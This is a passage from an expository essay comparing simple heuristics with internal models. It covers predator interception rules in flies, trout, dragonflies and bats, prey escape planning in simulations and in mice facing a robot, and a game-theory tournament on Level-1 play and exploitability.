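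In Gigerenzer's description, the hawk first aims at the point where it would meet the duck if the duck flew straight, and then keeps the resulting angle constant. Choosing that point requires a rough forecast, though the hawk makes it only once. Proportional navigation doesn't need this forecast, because steering by the rotation of the line of sight corrects a bad start.

Fabian, Sumner and colleagues (2018), in *Interception by two predatory fly species is explained by a proportional navigation*, tested such rules on two tiny predators, a robber fly and a killer fly. They filmed the flies at 1,000 frames a second as they chased beads that moved on a fishing line in nearly straight paths. For less predictable targets, they dangled a bead from a stick for the robber flies and released fruit flies near the killer flies. They then simulated each flight from the fly's real starting position and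 heading, using one steering rule at a time.

| | Robber fly | Killer fly |
|---|---|---|
| Body length | 6 mm | 4 mm |
| Distance of targets | 81–788 mm | 23–212 mm |
| Rotation of the line of sight, straight targets | 33° per second | 334° per second |
| Best-fitting *N* | about 3 | about 1.5 |
| Delay before the fly responds | 28 ms | 18 ms |

Proportional navigation reproduced the flights well, with simulated headings within 7 to 10 degrees of the real ones on average. When a target moved erratically, the rotation of the line of sight accounted for 59% of the variation in how fast robber flies turned, while the angle used in direct pursuit accounted for 1%. The two species' values of *N* suit the distances from which they attack. A value of 3 lets a hunter hit a steadily moving target with the least steering effort, and missiles generally use values from 3 to 5. Killer flies attack from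 much closer, where the line of sight rotates so fast that a value of 3 would make them overcorrect. When Fabian and colleagues swapped the two species' settings in simulation, both took longer routes to the target.

The same study suggests that hunters use a family of related rules rather than one universal heuristic. Gigerenzer's hawk keeps a constant angle between its own heading and the prey. This matches proportional navigation only when *N* is 1, and with that value the rule described the robber flies poorly. *Two pursuit strategies for a single sensorimotor control task in blowfly* (Varennes, Krapp and Viollet, 2020) found that male blowflies head straight at a target in the horizontal plane and keep it at an angle of 23 degrees in the vertical plane, with hardly any contribution from proportional navigation.

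Simple rules can also combine. When researchers put a large object in a robber fly's way, the fly often swerved round it and still caught its target. *Avoiding obstacles while intercepting a moving target* (Fabian, Sumner and colleagues, 2022) explains these detours by adding a second feedback rule, which turns the fly away from an obstacle whose image is growing.

The fly evidence has two gaps. Fabian's team analysed only the flights that ended in contact, which left out the attacks that the flies gave up on (36% in one species and 43% in the other). The team also compared feedback rules only with one another, not with a rule that includes a forecast. Most of the targets moved in nearly straight lines, so a forecast would have made little difference to the fly's path.

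### Half a metre behind

Every animal senses the world with a delay, because signals take time to travel through its nerves and muscles take time to respond. If a target moves at 5 metres per second and the hunter's delay is 0.1 seconds, the target is

5 × 0.1 = 0.5 metres

from where the hunter saw it by the time the hunter acts. A hunter that assumes the target has kept going in a straight line can remove this error, provided the assumption is correct. If the target turned by 45 degrees just after the hunter last saw it, the forecast is still only 0.38 metres out. If it turned by 90 degrees, the forecast is 0.71 metres out, and the hunter would have done better to aim at the old position. The two errors are equal for a turn of 60 degrees. A straight-line forecast therefore helps against gentle turns and makes things worse against sharp ones.

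Delay causes a second problem for feedback rules. A hunter that corrects strongly turns too far because it hasn't yet seen the effect of its last turn. Weaker corrections avoid this but make the hunter too slow to react when the prey dodges.

In *Fish couple forecasting with feedback control to chase and capture moving prey*, Martin, Sparks and colleagues (2024) studied this trade-off by projecting a moving dark spot onto a screen above rainbow trout in a flow tank. The trout attacked the spot as if it were food. When it was close, it suddenly changed direction by 26 to 45 degrees, and in some trials it turned back 50 milliseconds later. The trout took about 42 milliseconds to respond. In that time, the fastest spots, moving at 106 centimetres per second, travelled about 4.5 centimetres. Trout usually miss real prey if their strike is more than 1.5 centimetres off, but they came within that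 distance of the spot in about 92% of 112 trials.

Simulated fish that used proportional navigation with the same delay did significantly worse, whatever value of *N* the researchers chose. With low values they reacted too slowly to the turn, and with high values they overcorrected later. The model that fitted best, which the researchers call predictive pursuit, works in three steps:

1. The fish estimates where the target is now by extending its last observed movement in a straight line.
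2. The fish works out from its own recent motor commands how far it has moved in the meantime.
3. The fish turns in proportion to the angle between its heading and the target's predicted direction.

The last step is direct pursuit of a predicted position instead of an observed one. Simulated fish that followed these steps missed by about as much as the real ones. They also did well with a wide range of turning strengths, so a trout wouldn't need to tune the rule to each kind of prey. Separating the target's movement from the fish's own was important. A simpler forecast, which projected only the rotation of the line of sight, improved on plain proportional navigation but still did worse than the real fish.

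The simulated fish intercepted best when the forecast covered roughly the 42 milliseconds of delay, and they did worse when it covered much more. A fish about to reach its target is already on a collision course, and steering towards a position forecast further ahead takes it off that course.

The trout and fly results are compatible. Fabian's flies may not have needed forecasts because their delays are shorter, or they may make forecasts but the targets in those experiments were too predictable to reveal them. The trout evidence is also limited, because the experiment may have included as few as seven fish and Martin's team inferred the forecast from the fish's movements without observing it in the brain.

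### Dragonflies, bats and people

Dragonflies are among the most successful hunters known. *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies* (Bomphrey, Nakata and colleagues, 2016) gives capture rates of 83% to 97% and notes that several guidance rules fit dragonflies' flight paths equally well. Matteo Mischiati and colleagues (2015) learned more by tracking the position and orientation of a dragonfly's head and body separately while it intercepted prey. They found that the head turns in advance to keep the prey in view, compensating for both the dragonfly's own manoeuvres and the prey's expected motion. A dragonfly that only reacted would turn its head after the prey's image had moved across its eye. HHMI, the American research institute behind the study, says the behaviour combines prediction and reaction, which scientists had previously demonstrated only in vertebrates.

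Lin and Leonardo (2017), two members of the same team, also describe the dragonfly's steering as a set of rules in *Heuristic Rules Underlying Dragonfly Prey Selection and Interception*. The dragonfly gets directly beneath its prey, lines up its body with the prey's direction of flight, and keeps the prey in the sharpest part of its vision. It then only has to match the prey's speed while climbing. If the prey turns, the dragonfly manoeuvres to restore all three conditions. The two descriptions don't conflict, because the internal models help the dragonfly follow the rules despite its reaction delay.

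The researchers who proposed a simple rule for how bats pursue prey now think that prediction is involved. In 2006, the neuroscientist Cynthia Moss's laboratory proposed that a flying bat keeps its prey in a constant direction, which needs no model of the prey's motion. But a bat locates prey from separate echoes, so each position it hears is slightly out of date. The laboratory later trained big brown bats to sit on a platform and track a target moving sideways, and the bats aimed their heads ahead of it, as if they had estimated its speed from several echoes. *Bat target tracking strategies for prey interception* (Salles, Diebold and Moss, 2021) extended the predictive account to flight and compared it with the constant-direction rule in simulation. The two produced similar paths to the prey, so it remains unclear which better describes bats in flight.

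In all these cases the animal predicts that its target will carry on roughly as before. In *Flexible prediction of opponent motion with internal representation in interception behavior* (2021), Tsutsui, Fujii and colleagues looked for a harder kind of prediction, in which a pursuer expects a turn before it happens. Twelve men played a chasing game in pairs. One used a joystick to steer an attacking disc towards a line, while the other tried to catch it with a defending disc that had the same top speed, 5.5 centimetres per second. Defenders typically took about 250 milliseconds to follow a turn. In that time, an attacker at top speed covers 1.4 centimetres, more than the width of a disc.

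Some of the defenders' turns came too soon to be reactions. Tsutsui's team counted a turn as anticipatory if it came less than 150 milliseconds after the attacker's.

| Width of the pitch | Anticipatory turns | Successful defences |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 cm | 14% | 97% |
| 15 cm | 9% | 91% |
| 30 cm | 4% | 59% |

Defenders succeeded more often on narrow pitches, but attackers there also have less room to get past, so the higher success rates don't show that anticipation worked. Defenders sometimes guessed wrong and turned when the attacker did not. On average, they changed direction more often than the attackers in all three conditions. A defender who turned at random would also sometimes turn the right way early, so the early turns alone don't prove that people can predict an opponent.

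To find out whether the turns were predictable, the researchers trained neural networks on the games of 11 participants and tested them on the twelfth. The networks predicted the attacker's path from the two discs' current movements and relative position better than a straight-line forecast did. Adding information about earlier movements didn't improve the predictions. Attackers' behaviour therefore contained regularities that a defender could learn, although the study doesn't show that the defenders relied on them.

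### Does a short forecast count as a rich model?

The trout's forecast meets the definition of a world model because the fish uses it to predict what will happen, including the effect of its own movements. The model is small, covering about a twenty-fifth of a second and using only the target's last position and velocity and the fish's own recent motor commands. The fish doesn't compare alternative courses of action, so it isn't planning. Its assumption that the prey will move in a straight line could also count as a heuristic, since it ignores everything else about the prey, such as which way the prey usually dodges.

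This evidence counts against the strong claim that interception never involves an internal model. It also counts against the idea that a hunter must work out the whole trajectory, because the forecast only updates the information that a simple steering rule needs. An outfielder could also combine a limited forecast with a simple rule, without solving differential equations or doing without a model entirely.

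Martin and colleagues mention evidence that macaques playing a chasing game steer towards where the target will be about 800 milliseconds later, nearly 20 times as far ahead as the trout. A person who expects an attacker to turn also needs some knowledge of how attackers behave, not just of how objects move. Fleeing animals often have to weigh up several quite different routes, which none of these pursuers has to do.

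### Escaping through clutter

*Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) uses simulations to test when planning helps prey survive. The prey crosses a 15-by-15 grid to reach safety, moving one cell at a time. The predator starts in a random place and is on average 1.5 times as fast as the prey. On 75% of its moves, it heads for the prey or for where it estimates the prey is hiding, and the rest are random. A run ends when the prey reaches safety, the predator catches it, or 200 steps have passed.

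The planning prey uses tree search, which chess and Go programs also use. The prey imagines a move, the predator's response, its own next move, and so on until it escapes or dies. It repeats this many times, concentrating on moves that have gone well so far, and then chooses a real move. If the predator is out of sight, each imagined run starts with the predator in one of the places it could be. The prey plans again after every real move. Mugan and MacIver let the prey simulate 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 future states. Even 5,000 states cover all possibilities only about six moves ahead, while safety is at least 14 moves away.

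The prey that acts from habit picks a route from a library taken from runs in which the 5,000-state planner survived, and follows it to the end, whatever the predator does. If it can see the predator at the start, it picks only from routes that worked against a predator in that position. When a route leads to safety, the prey is more likely to choose it in later runs.

In an empty grid, where the prey could see between one and five cells ahead, habit did about as well as planning at every range. Planning with more states helped more when the prey could see further, but the successful routes mostly ran along the edges and were so alike that the prey could memorise them. Mugan and MacIver then let the prey see as far as obstacles allowed, and tested 200 grids with different amounts of clutter. They measured clutter by entropy, which here depends on the share of blocked cells, and the table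 converts it into approximate numbers of blocked cells out of 225.

| Clutter | Blocked cells | Routes that worked for the planner | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–12 | much alike | no significant difference |
| Middling | 18–33 | varied | planning clearly better than habit |
| High | 43–71 | much alike | no significant difference |

In moderately cluttered grids, the prey has several promising routes, and the best one depends on what the predator does next. Prey that planned in these grids hid behind obstacles, moved back and forth to stay out of sight, and lured the predator away before trying to escape. Densely cluttered grids have too few routes for planning to make much difference.

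The advantage of planning also depended on good information. When Mugan and MacIver limited the prey's sight to five cells or fewer in the grids that had allowed the most varied routes, planners survived no more often than habit-based prey with an unrestricted view. The simulation supports Sterelny's argument that flexible representations benefit a mind with many possible responses. It does not support his argument that unreliable cues favour richer models, because it includes no false signals and the planner does best when it can see the predator clearly and often.

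### What the comparison leaves out

The habits in this study are much weaker than the heuristics Gigerenzer has in mind. An outfielder using the gaze heuristic responds to the ball throughout the run, whereas the habitual prey can't change course even if the predator is waiting at the next corner. The design isolates the value of reacting to new circumstances, as Mugan and MacIver intended, but it doesn't show that prey have to plan to get this value. Prey following a simple rule such as "keep an obstacle between yourself and the predator" would also react at every step, but Mugan and MacIver didn't test such a rule.

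The planner also had a complete map of the grid and an accurate model of how the predator chooses its moves, both of which a wild animal would have to learn. An animal with a wrong model might plan a move that puts it in danger. Such a model would be harder to learn if the predator learned from earlier chases or the prey moved unpredictably. *Unpredictability of escape trajectory explains predator evasion ability* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2017) reports such unpredictable movement in desert rodents.

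Mugan and MacIver connect their results to vertebrates' move onto land, which began about 380 million years ago. Animals can see roughly 100 times as far in air as in water, and savannas have the patchy mix of open ground and cover in which the simulated planners did best. This could explain why planning evolved mainly in land animals, but a simulation can show only that planning would have been useful, not that it evolved for this reason.

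Mugan and MacIver also tested hybrid prey that follow a habit in enclosed places and start planning when they move into a well-connected area, with many ways to go and many places from which a predator could see them. Their survival rate did not differ significantly from that of prey that always planned. The layout of the space thus provides a simple cue for when planning is worthwhile. Some evidence suggests that rats do something similar. When a rat pauses at a junction in a maze, activity in its hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory for places, can represent positions further along the path, as if the rat were imagining where it might go.

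### Live mice against a robot

Malcolm MacIver's laboratory then built a physical version of the task. In a six-sided arena 2.34 metres across, a thirsty mouse must get past obstacles to reach water while a robot hunts it. If the robot gets within 27.5 centimetres, it hits the mouse with an unpleasant puff of air. The robot follows a simple rule. It drives to where it last saw the mouse or, if it can't see the mouse, to a random place out of its view. *Achieving mouse-level strategic evasion performance using real-time computational planning* (Espinosa, Wink and colleagues, 2022) reports that two trained mice made 230 runs and avoided the puff in 86% of them.

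Espinosa's team wanted a planning program that did as well as the mice. In simulation, a standard tree search had to examine about 175,000 branches before each move to match them. But a mouse moving at its average speed of 0.76 metres per second reaches the next cell in about 0.15 seconds, and the team's computer could examine only about 1,000 branches in the time available. The team therefore had the program plan only at places where the surroundings change from enclosed to open, and consider only the shortest routes between those places. With this restriction, it matched the mice using about 100 branches. When each program controlled a robot prey in the real arena for 100 runs, only the restricted one came close to the mice's survival rate.

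The program plans, using a heuristic to choose where to plan. Its success shows that an animal could plan well enough for this task with modest computation, which answers one common objection to planning in small brains. It doesn't show that mice plan, because an animal could reach the same survival rate without planning. The program also started with a map and a model of the robot, while the mice had to learn about both during training.

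*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025), a later study, suggests that the mice do behave differently from a planner. It compared eight mice in the arena with an artificial agent trained in a simulation of the arena. The agent learned a model of the environment and used it to plan. It reached the goal safely about 80% of the time, close to the mice's 86%, but behaved very differently along the way.

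| | Mice | Planning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the arena visited | 77% | 21% |
| Runs that mostly followed walls | about 70% | 0% |
| Runs that began with a wait | 28% | 0% |
| Average length of a run | 14.0 steps | 7.1 steps |

The mice stopped at the entrance and peeked out from behind obstacles when they couldn't see the robot. The agent took the direct route even when that brought it close to danger. Mice also began avoiding the robot after one puff of air, while the agent needed many.

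The agent's recklessness had more to do with its rewards than with the quality of its model. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 point for a capture. A shortcut that made capture one percentage point more likely would lower the expected result by only 0.02 points, so saving a few steps could easily be worth it. Han and colleagues made captures count 200 times as much during training, which would raise that loss to about 2 points, twice the reward for reaching the goal. They also trained the agent to avoid situations in which its possible actions differed greatly in value, as they do when the robot is near. The modified agent began 32% of its runs with a wait and took 13.9 steps on average, much like the mice, but it still used the middle of the arena more than they did. Han's team suspects that mice have an inborn tendency to stay near walls, however well they know the task.

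If so, part of the mice's caution is a simple rule. Other experiments also find simple rules alongside learned knowledge of a place. *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* (2022) describes mice that explored a raised platform connected to a shelter by three paths. After about ten minutes, the researchers frightened them with threatening sights and sounds. The mice took the direct path in 60% of 47 escapes when it was open, but in only 18% of 61 when it was a dead end. Their choice depended on a path's length and how directly it pointed towards the shelter. A mouse can apply such a rule quickly, but only after learning where the paths lead.

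Some mice in the arena also seem to bait the robot, attracting its attention and then retreating, according to Han's team. *Catch me if you can* (2024) describes wild striped field mice, filmed near a forest in Warsaw, that dodged pursuers flexibly enough to suggest deliberate deception. A mouse might bait a pursuer because it can predict how the pursuer will respond, but it could also learn by trial and error that baiting works. In the arena, baiting could keep working indefinitely because the robot followed the same fixed rule in every run and didn't learn.

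## Can simple heuristics succeed against strategic opponents?

A human rival has interests and may try to predict the other player's moves, whereas the robot that hunted the mice followed one fixed rule and had nothing to gain by changing it. Sterelny expected rules of thumb to fail against strategic opponents, and Spiliopoulos and Hertwig tested his prediction in a computer tournament between ten ways of playing a game. A heuristic that ignores what the opponent wants was among the best in most of the tournament. But it did badly in competitive games against an opponent who could predict it, which is the case closest to the ones Sterelny had in mind.

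### A game as a table of payoffs

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In the tournament's games, two players each choose one action at the same time, without communicating, and play only once. A table called a payoff matrix shows both players' payoffs for every combination of actions. In this example from Spiliopoulos and Hertwig, one player picks a row and the other a column. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

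| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 58 and 57 | 32 and 89 | 94 and 41 |
| Middle | 34 and 46 | 23 and 31 | 37 and 16 |
| Down | 70 and 74 | 41 and 12 | 23 and 53 |

A Level-1 player acts as if the opponent were choosing at random. For the row player, this means averaging their own payoffs in each row and taking the best:

Up: (58 + 32 + 94) / 3 = 61.3

Middle: (34 + 23 + 37) / 3 = 31.3

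Down: (70 + 41 + 23) / 3 = 44.7

A Level-1 player therefore picks Up, without looking at any of the column player's payoffs.

Middle is a dominated action, meaning that another action (here Up) gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. Right is dominated too, because Left always gives the column player a higher payoff. A Dominance-1 player crosses out the opponent's dominated actions and then averages what remains. Without the Right column, Up averages 45 and Down averages 55.5, so a Dominance-1 player picks Down, which is the better choice against any sensible opponent. Up looked attractive to the Level-1 player because of the 94, which the row player gets only if the column player mistakenly chooses Right.

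Economists call a player who chooses at random Level-0. A Level-1 player gives the best reply to Level-0, a Level-2 player gives the best reply to Level-1, and so on. In the example, Left has the highest average payoff for the column player. A Level-2 row player therefore expects Left and picks Down, for a payoff of 70.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Down and Left form one here, because switching alone would reduce the row player's payoff from 70 to 58 or 34, and the column player's from 74 to 12 or 53. Some games have several equilibria. Others, like rock-paper-scissors, have none in which each player settles on one action, because at least one player could always do better by switching. The mathematician John Nash proved that these games still have an equilibrium if players can randomise, which in rock-paper-scissors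 means making each move a third of the time. Economists call an equilibrium mixed if players randomise and pure if they don't.

An equilibrium strategy is sure to be a best reply only if the opponent plays the same equilibrium. If a game has several equilibria, both players have to settle on the same one.

### How people play a game once

Spiliopoulos and Hertwig list 11 analyses of how people played such games in experiments. Level-1 was the most common policy in six of them (once in a tie) and second in three more. Level-2 came first in three and Dominance-1 in two. The Nash equilibrium never came first and reached the top three in only four analyses. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig also cite evidence that the action a Level-1 player would choose was the most popular in 72% of games from earlier experiments and in 87% of randomly generated games.

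People who choose the same action as a Level-1 player may still have reasoned differently. In the example, someone who goes for the highest number in the table would also pick Up. Five of the 11 analyses therefore recorded which payoffs people looked at, since a Level-1 player doesn't need to look at the opponent's payoffs. Level-1 came first in three of these five, including the tie.

However, people sometimes adjust to who they are playing, which a strict Level-1 player would not do. In one experiment, participants knew whether their opponent was a grandmother, a game theorist or another participant. They were less sure what the grandmother would do, and more of them chose a cautious action against her than against the theorist.

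### The tournament

The ten policies, as Spiliopoulos and Hertwig call them, ranged from choosing at random to playing a Nash equilibrium:

| Policy | What the player chooses | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Random | any action | any |
| MaxMax | the action with the highest possible payoff | Up |
| MaxMin | the action whose worst payoff is highest | Up |
| Level-1 | the action with the best average payoff | Up |
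| Equality | the action that could give the most equal payoffs | Up |
| Social maximum | the action that could give the highest joint payoff | Down |
| Dominance-1 | the best average, leaving out the opponent's dominated actions | Down |
| Level-2 | the best reply to Level-1 | Down |
| Level-3 | the best reply to Level-2 | Down |
| Nash | the player's part of a pure equilibrium | Down |

Each player had between 2 and 20 actions, and the payoffs were random numbers that averaged zero. In competitive games, what was good for one player tended to be bad for the other (a correlation of −0.5). In cooperative games their payoffs tended to rise and fall together (+0.5), and in neutral games they were unrelated. The researchers also hid up to 80% of the payoffs, in steps of five percentage points, and players filled the gaps with estimates based on the payoffs they could see. This gives

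19 sizes × 3 degrees of competition × 17 levels of missing payoffs = 969 environments

In each environment, every policy played against every policy, including itself, in 25,000 random games.

Spiliopoulos and Hertwig scored each policy in three ways. The first score is the policy's average payoff if all opponents are equally likely, with Level-1 and Dominance-1 counted as one opponent because they make the same choices in most large games. The second is its average payoff against the opponent it does worst against. For the third, they ranked the ten policies under every possible mix of opponents and averaged each policy's ranks.

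The table gives the first two scores, averaged over all sizes and all levels of missing payoffs. It leaves out Equality, which did about as badly as Random.

| Policy | Average opponent, competitive | Average opponent, neutral | Average opponent, cooperative | Worst opponent, competitive | Worst opponent, neutral | Worst opponent, cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −4.3 | 0.9 | 7.3 | −15.3 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
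| MaxMax | 5.4 | 14.2 | 32.2 | −8.6 | 9.2 | 10.8 |
| MaxMin | 12.5 | 16.5 | 23.7 | 3.8 | 14.5 | 16.2 |
| Level-1 | 16.0 | 25.7 | 40.6 | −23.5 | 22.2 | 25.0 |
| Social maximum | 3.4 | 20.4 | 44.8 | −9.8 | 7.1 | 10.7 |
| Dominance-1 | 16.4 | 26.1 | 40.8 | −21.6 | 21.8 | 24.5 |
| Level-2 | 12.4 | 23.3 | 38.5 | −39.1 | 7.6 | 8.2 |
| Level-3 | 12.1 | 21.6 | 37.3 | −2.1 | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Nash | 1.9 | 18.7 | 43.1 | −8.7 | 6.0 | 9.4 |

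Against an average opponent, Level-1 and Dominance-1 earned the most in competitive and neutral games, while Social maximum and Nash did better in cooperative games. The rankings across all mixes of opponents were similar. Dominance-1 ranked first and Level-1 second in competitive and neutral games, and Social maximum ranked first in cooperative games.

Level-1 is more like tallying than take-the-best, because the player gives equal weight to everything the opponent might do. It isn't especially frugal, since with 20 actions a Level-1 player averages 400 payoffs. MaxMax and MaxMin are closer to take-the-best, because a single payoff decides the choice. They earned much less than Level-1 against an average opponent, so the tournament supports equal weighting more than deciding by one reason.

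### Why does ignoring the opponent work?

A Level-1 player never picks a dominated action. If Up has a higher payoff than Middle in every column, it must also have the higher average. The player thus avoids the clearest mistakes without predicting anything about the opponent.

Averaging also reduces the harm from missing payoffs. Suppose the row player in the example can't see the 70 for Down and Left, and fills in 43, the average of their other eight payoffs. The average for Down drops from 44.7 to about 36, but Up already had a higher average, so a Level-1 player makes the same choice. But a player looking for a Nash equilibrium would now think Up is the best reply to Left. Down and Left would no longer look like an equilibrium, and the game would appear to have no pure equilibrium.

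Spiliopoulos and Hertwig measured consistency by counting how often players made the choice they would have made with every payoff visible. Across the environments with missing payoffs, Level-1 players did so in 35% to 37% of games. Nash players were consistent in 28% of neutral games and 17% of competitive ones, where choosing at random would give 14%. Consistency alone isn't enough, though, since Equality was the most consistent policy, at 39%, but earned almost nothing in neutral games.

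Wrong estimates of the opponent's payoffs also can't mislead a Level-1 player, who ignores those payoffs. When the researchers hid only the opponent's payoffs, Level-1 and Dominance-1 did even better relative to the other policies.

Level-2 and Level-3 players, by contrast, rely entirely on one prediction. In competitive games, Level-2 players averaged 66.1 against Level-1 opponents, whom they predict correctly, but −39.1 against Level-3 opponents, who predict them. A definite model of the opponent is very useful if correct but harmful otherwise, and a player who meets a stranger once has little chance to check it.

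### Playing against someone who predicts you

Level-1's good results against an average opponent hide large differences between opponents:

| Level-1's average payoff against | Competitive games | Neutral games | Cooperative games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.7 | 24.1 | 25.7 |
| Level-1 | 10.4 | 24.0 | 41.0 |
| Level-2 | −23.5 | 23.4 | 74.1 |

A Level-2 opponent predicts what the Level-1 player will do and takes the action that is best for themselves. In cooperative games, that action is usually good for the Level-1 player too, so being predictable is a great advantage. In neutral games, being predictable makes almost no difference. In competitive games, the Level-1 player does worse than someone choosing at random against their own worst opponent. In the example game, for instance, a Level-2 column player expects Up and picks Centre for a payoff of 89, which leaves the Level-1 player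 with 32, the lowest payoff in that row.

This result supports Sterelny. Level-2 players have only a very simple model of their opponent, but that is enough to exploit a player who has none. Hertwig and colleagues nevertheless call the tournament "diametrically opposed" to his argument about competitive environments, because Level-1 and Dominance-1 beat Nash on all three scores. That is true when competitive, neutral and cooperative games are averaged together, but in competitive games alone, Nash had a better worst-case score (−8.7) than Level-1 (−23.5) or Dominance-1 (−21.6).

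Gigerenzer's side can reply that a heuristic still had the best worst-case result in competitive games. MaxMin players averaged 3.8 against their worst opponent, and they need no knowledge of the opponent's payoffs or reasoning. Game size also matters. Level-1 held up fairly well in competitive games with five or fewer actions, and Nash had the best worst case only in games with two actions.

How much the worst case matters depends on how common Level-2 opponents are. They make up one-ninth of the opponents in the average score, or 11%. The tournament's results for each pair of policies imply that if this share rose to about 15%, with the others still evenly divided, Level-3 players would earn as much as Level-1 players in competitive games, and above 15% they would earn more. A share of 15% is plausible given how common Level-2 was in the experiments with people, although few of those experiments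 used competitive games.

Spiliopoulos and Hertwig's book chapter *Strategic uncertainty and incomplete information* (2019) comes with an interactive tool that lets users choose the mix of opponents. Level-1 and Dominance-1 remain highly competitive across a wide range of mixes, whereas a policy like Nash does well only if most opponents behave as it assumes. This is good evidence for Level-1 against opponents whose policies don't depend on one's own, but weaker evidence of how it does against an opponent who picks a policy because it beats Level-1.

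Players in the tournament also could not deceive each other, because payoffs were missing at random and no player could hide one or send a false signal. Sterelny had asked for tests of how well people judge whether someone is lying to them or will be a reliable partner. The tournament shows that a simple rule can cope with not knowing what an opponent will do, but it did not test whether a simple rule can judge when to believe one.

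### Were the rivals strong enough?

Nash players in the tournament used only pure equilibria and chose at random when a game had none. This rarely mattered in cooperative games, because at most 7% had no pure equilibrium. Among competitive games with full information, 21% of those with two actions had none, rising to 55% with four actions and 93% with 20. The Nash policy therefore behaved like the Random policy in most of the largest competitive games.

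Spiliopoulos and Hertwig give two reasons for leaving out mixed equilibria. The first is that finding all the equilibria of a single game with 20 actions takes about 8.4 hours of computation, though finding just one is usually much faster. The second, for which they quote the economist Ariel Rubinstein, is that people seem reluctant to leave their decisions to chance.

These are good reasons when describing people, but weaker ones when testing whether sophisticated play improves a player's results, because randomising is the standard defence against being predicted. In a game of pure conflict, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a mixed equilibrium strategy guarantees a player a minimum average payoff even if the opponent knows the exact probabilities. The tournament therefore left out the strategy best suited to the situation in which Level-1 does worst.

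In games with at least one pure equilibrium, Nash was among the top policies against an average opponent, alongside Level-1 and Dominance-1 in competitive and neutral games and Social maximum in cooperative ones. It still scored well below Level-1 and Dominance-1 against the worst opponent. Much of Nash's poor performance in competitive games therefore came from games where it did not identify an action to choose. But even in games where it did, players gained little from the extra calculation.

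The tournament also had no policy that allowed for several kinds of opponent at once. Level-2 and Level-3 players each assume that all their opponents reason in the same way. In the example game, a player who thought the opponent was equally likely to use any of the ten policies would expect Left 73% of the time, Centre 23% and Right 3%. They would choose Down, which yields 61.7 on average against this mix, compared with 53.1 for Up.

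There is some evidence that treating opponents as a mixture of reasoning levels helps against real people. Colin Camerer and colleagues calculated how much more participants in past experiments would have earned by using a theory to predict their opponents and then choosing the best reply. Using a mixture of levels generally raised earnings more than using the Nash equilibrium, which sometimes lowered them. A player who reasons this way would support Sterelny's case for richer models better than a Nash or Level-3 player, because the player's model includes uncertainty about what kind of opponent they face.

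### Would Level-1 survive over time?

Players in the tournament couldn't give up a policy that was doing badly. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig conjecture that if players could switch, Level-1 and Dominance-1 would remain important in many environments, because these policies do well against so many mixes of opponents. But they expect exceptions. Social maximum does extremely well against itself, so it could take over once enough players use it. And in games that reward outwitting the opponent, the success of Level-1 would attract Level-2 players, whose success would attract Level-3 players, and so on, perhaps as far as Nash. How far this goes would depend on how much effort the more complex policies take.

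Spiliopoulos tested this in a 2021 follow-up in which policies that earned more became more common. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023), in *Ecological rationality and economics*, report that the surviving heuristics depended on the kind of game and on how heavily he penalised complexity. Simple and sophisticated policies often ended up coexisting, as they do in experiments with people. This fits the conjecture that simple rules can last, but gives no reason to expect them to replace more complex ones. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer, in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, study randomly generated games and note that players' strategies may reach an equilibrium in some situations and keep oscillating in others.

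The penalty for complexity can also work against heuristics. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* argues that this penalty adds up over all the situations an agent meets, so one sophisticated strategy that works across many of them may incur a smaller total penalty than a separate simple strategy for each. Level-1 partly avoids this objection because a player can use it in any game. But a player who wanted the best heuristic each time would need Social maximum for cooperative games, Level-1 or Dominance-1 for neutral ones, and MaxMin for competitive games against a shrewd opponent. They would also have to recognise the kind of game and how shrewd the opponent was.

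## What happens when an opponent learns the rule or fakes the cue?

In Spiliopoulos and Hertwig's tournament, choosing the action with the best average payoff worked well against most opponents, but not against one who could predict it. Game theorists measure this weakness as exploitability, the amount by which an opponent who knows a player's rule can push that player's payoff below what the player could have guaranteed.

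A small zero-sum game shows how to calculate it. The row player gains the amount in the table, and the opponent, who picks the column, loses the same amount.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 |

Row A has the higher average payoff, 2 compared with 1.5, so a player who follows the best-average rule always picks A. Against an opponent who chooses at random, the player earns 2 a round on average. An opponent who knows the rule always picks Right, and the player gets nothing.

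The player can do better by choosing at random with the right odds. If the player picks A with probability *p*, the expected payoff is

against Left: 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*

against Right: 0*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 2*p*

Both equal 1.6 when *p* is one in five. Any other value of *p* lowers one of them, so 1.6 is the most the player can guarantee. This guarantee holds even if the opponent knows the odds, as long as they don't know the result of each draw.

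| Rule | Against a random opponent | Against an opponent who knows the rule | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A (best average) | 2.00 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Always B (best worst case) | 1.50 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| A half the time | 1.75 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| A one time in five | 1.60 | 1.6 | 0 |

Playing safe lowers the payoff against a random opponent from 2 to 1.6. If a fraction *k* of opponents know the rule and the rest choose at random, always playing A earns 2(1 − *k*), which is more than 1.6 only if *k* is below 20%. This best-average rule is therefore reasonable among strangers but bad against a rival who has watched the player before.

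### Simple and unexploitable

A rule can be simple without being exploitable. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One player wins a euro from the other if the sides match and loses a euro if they differ. A player who always shows heads loses every round once the opponent notices. Flipping the coin is just as simple and requires no model of anything, yet it breaks even on average against any opponent.

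A complicated rule can be as exploitable as "always heads". Suppose a player predicts the opponent's next choice from their past choices and shows the best reply. An opponent who knows the prediction method can work out what the player will show and win every round. A player who flips a coin avoids this, but only breaks even on average against someone who always shows heads, while a player who noticed the habit could win every round. Exploiting an opponent requires predicting their choices, and a player who acts on those predictions in a regular way becomes predictable too.

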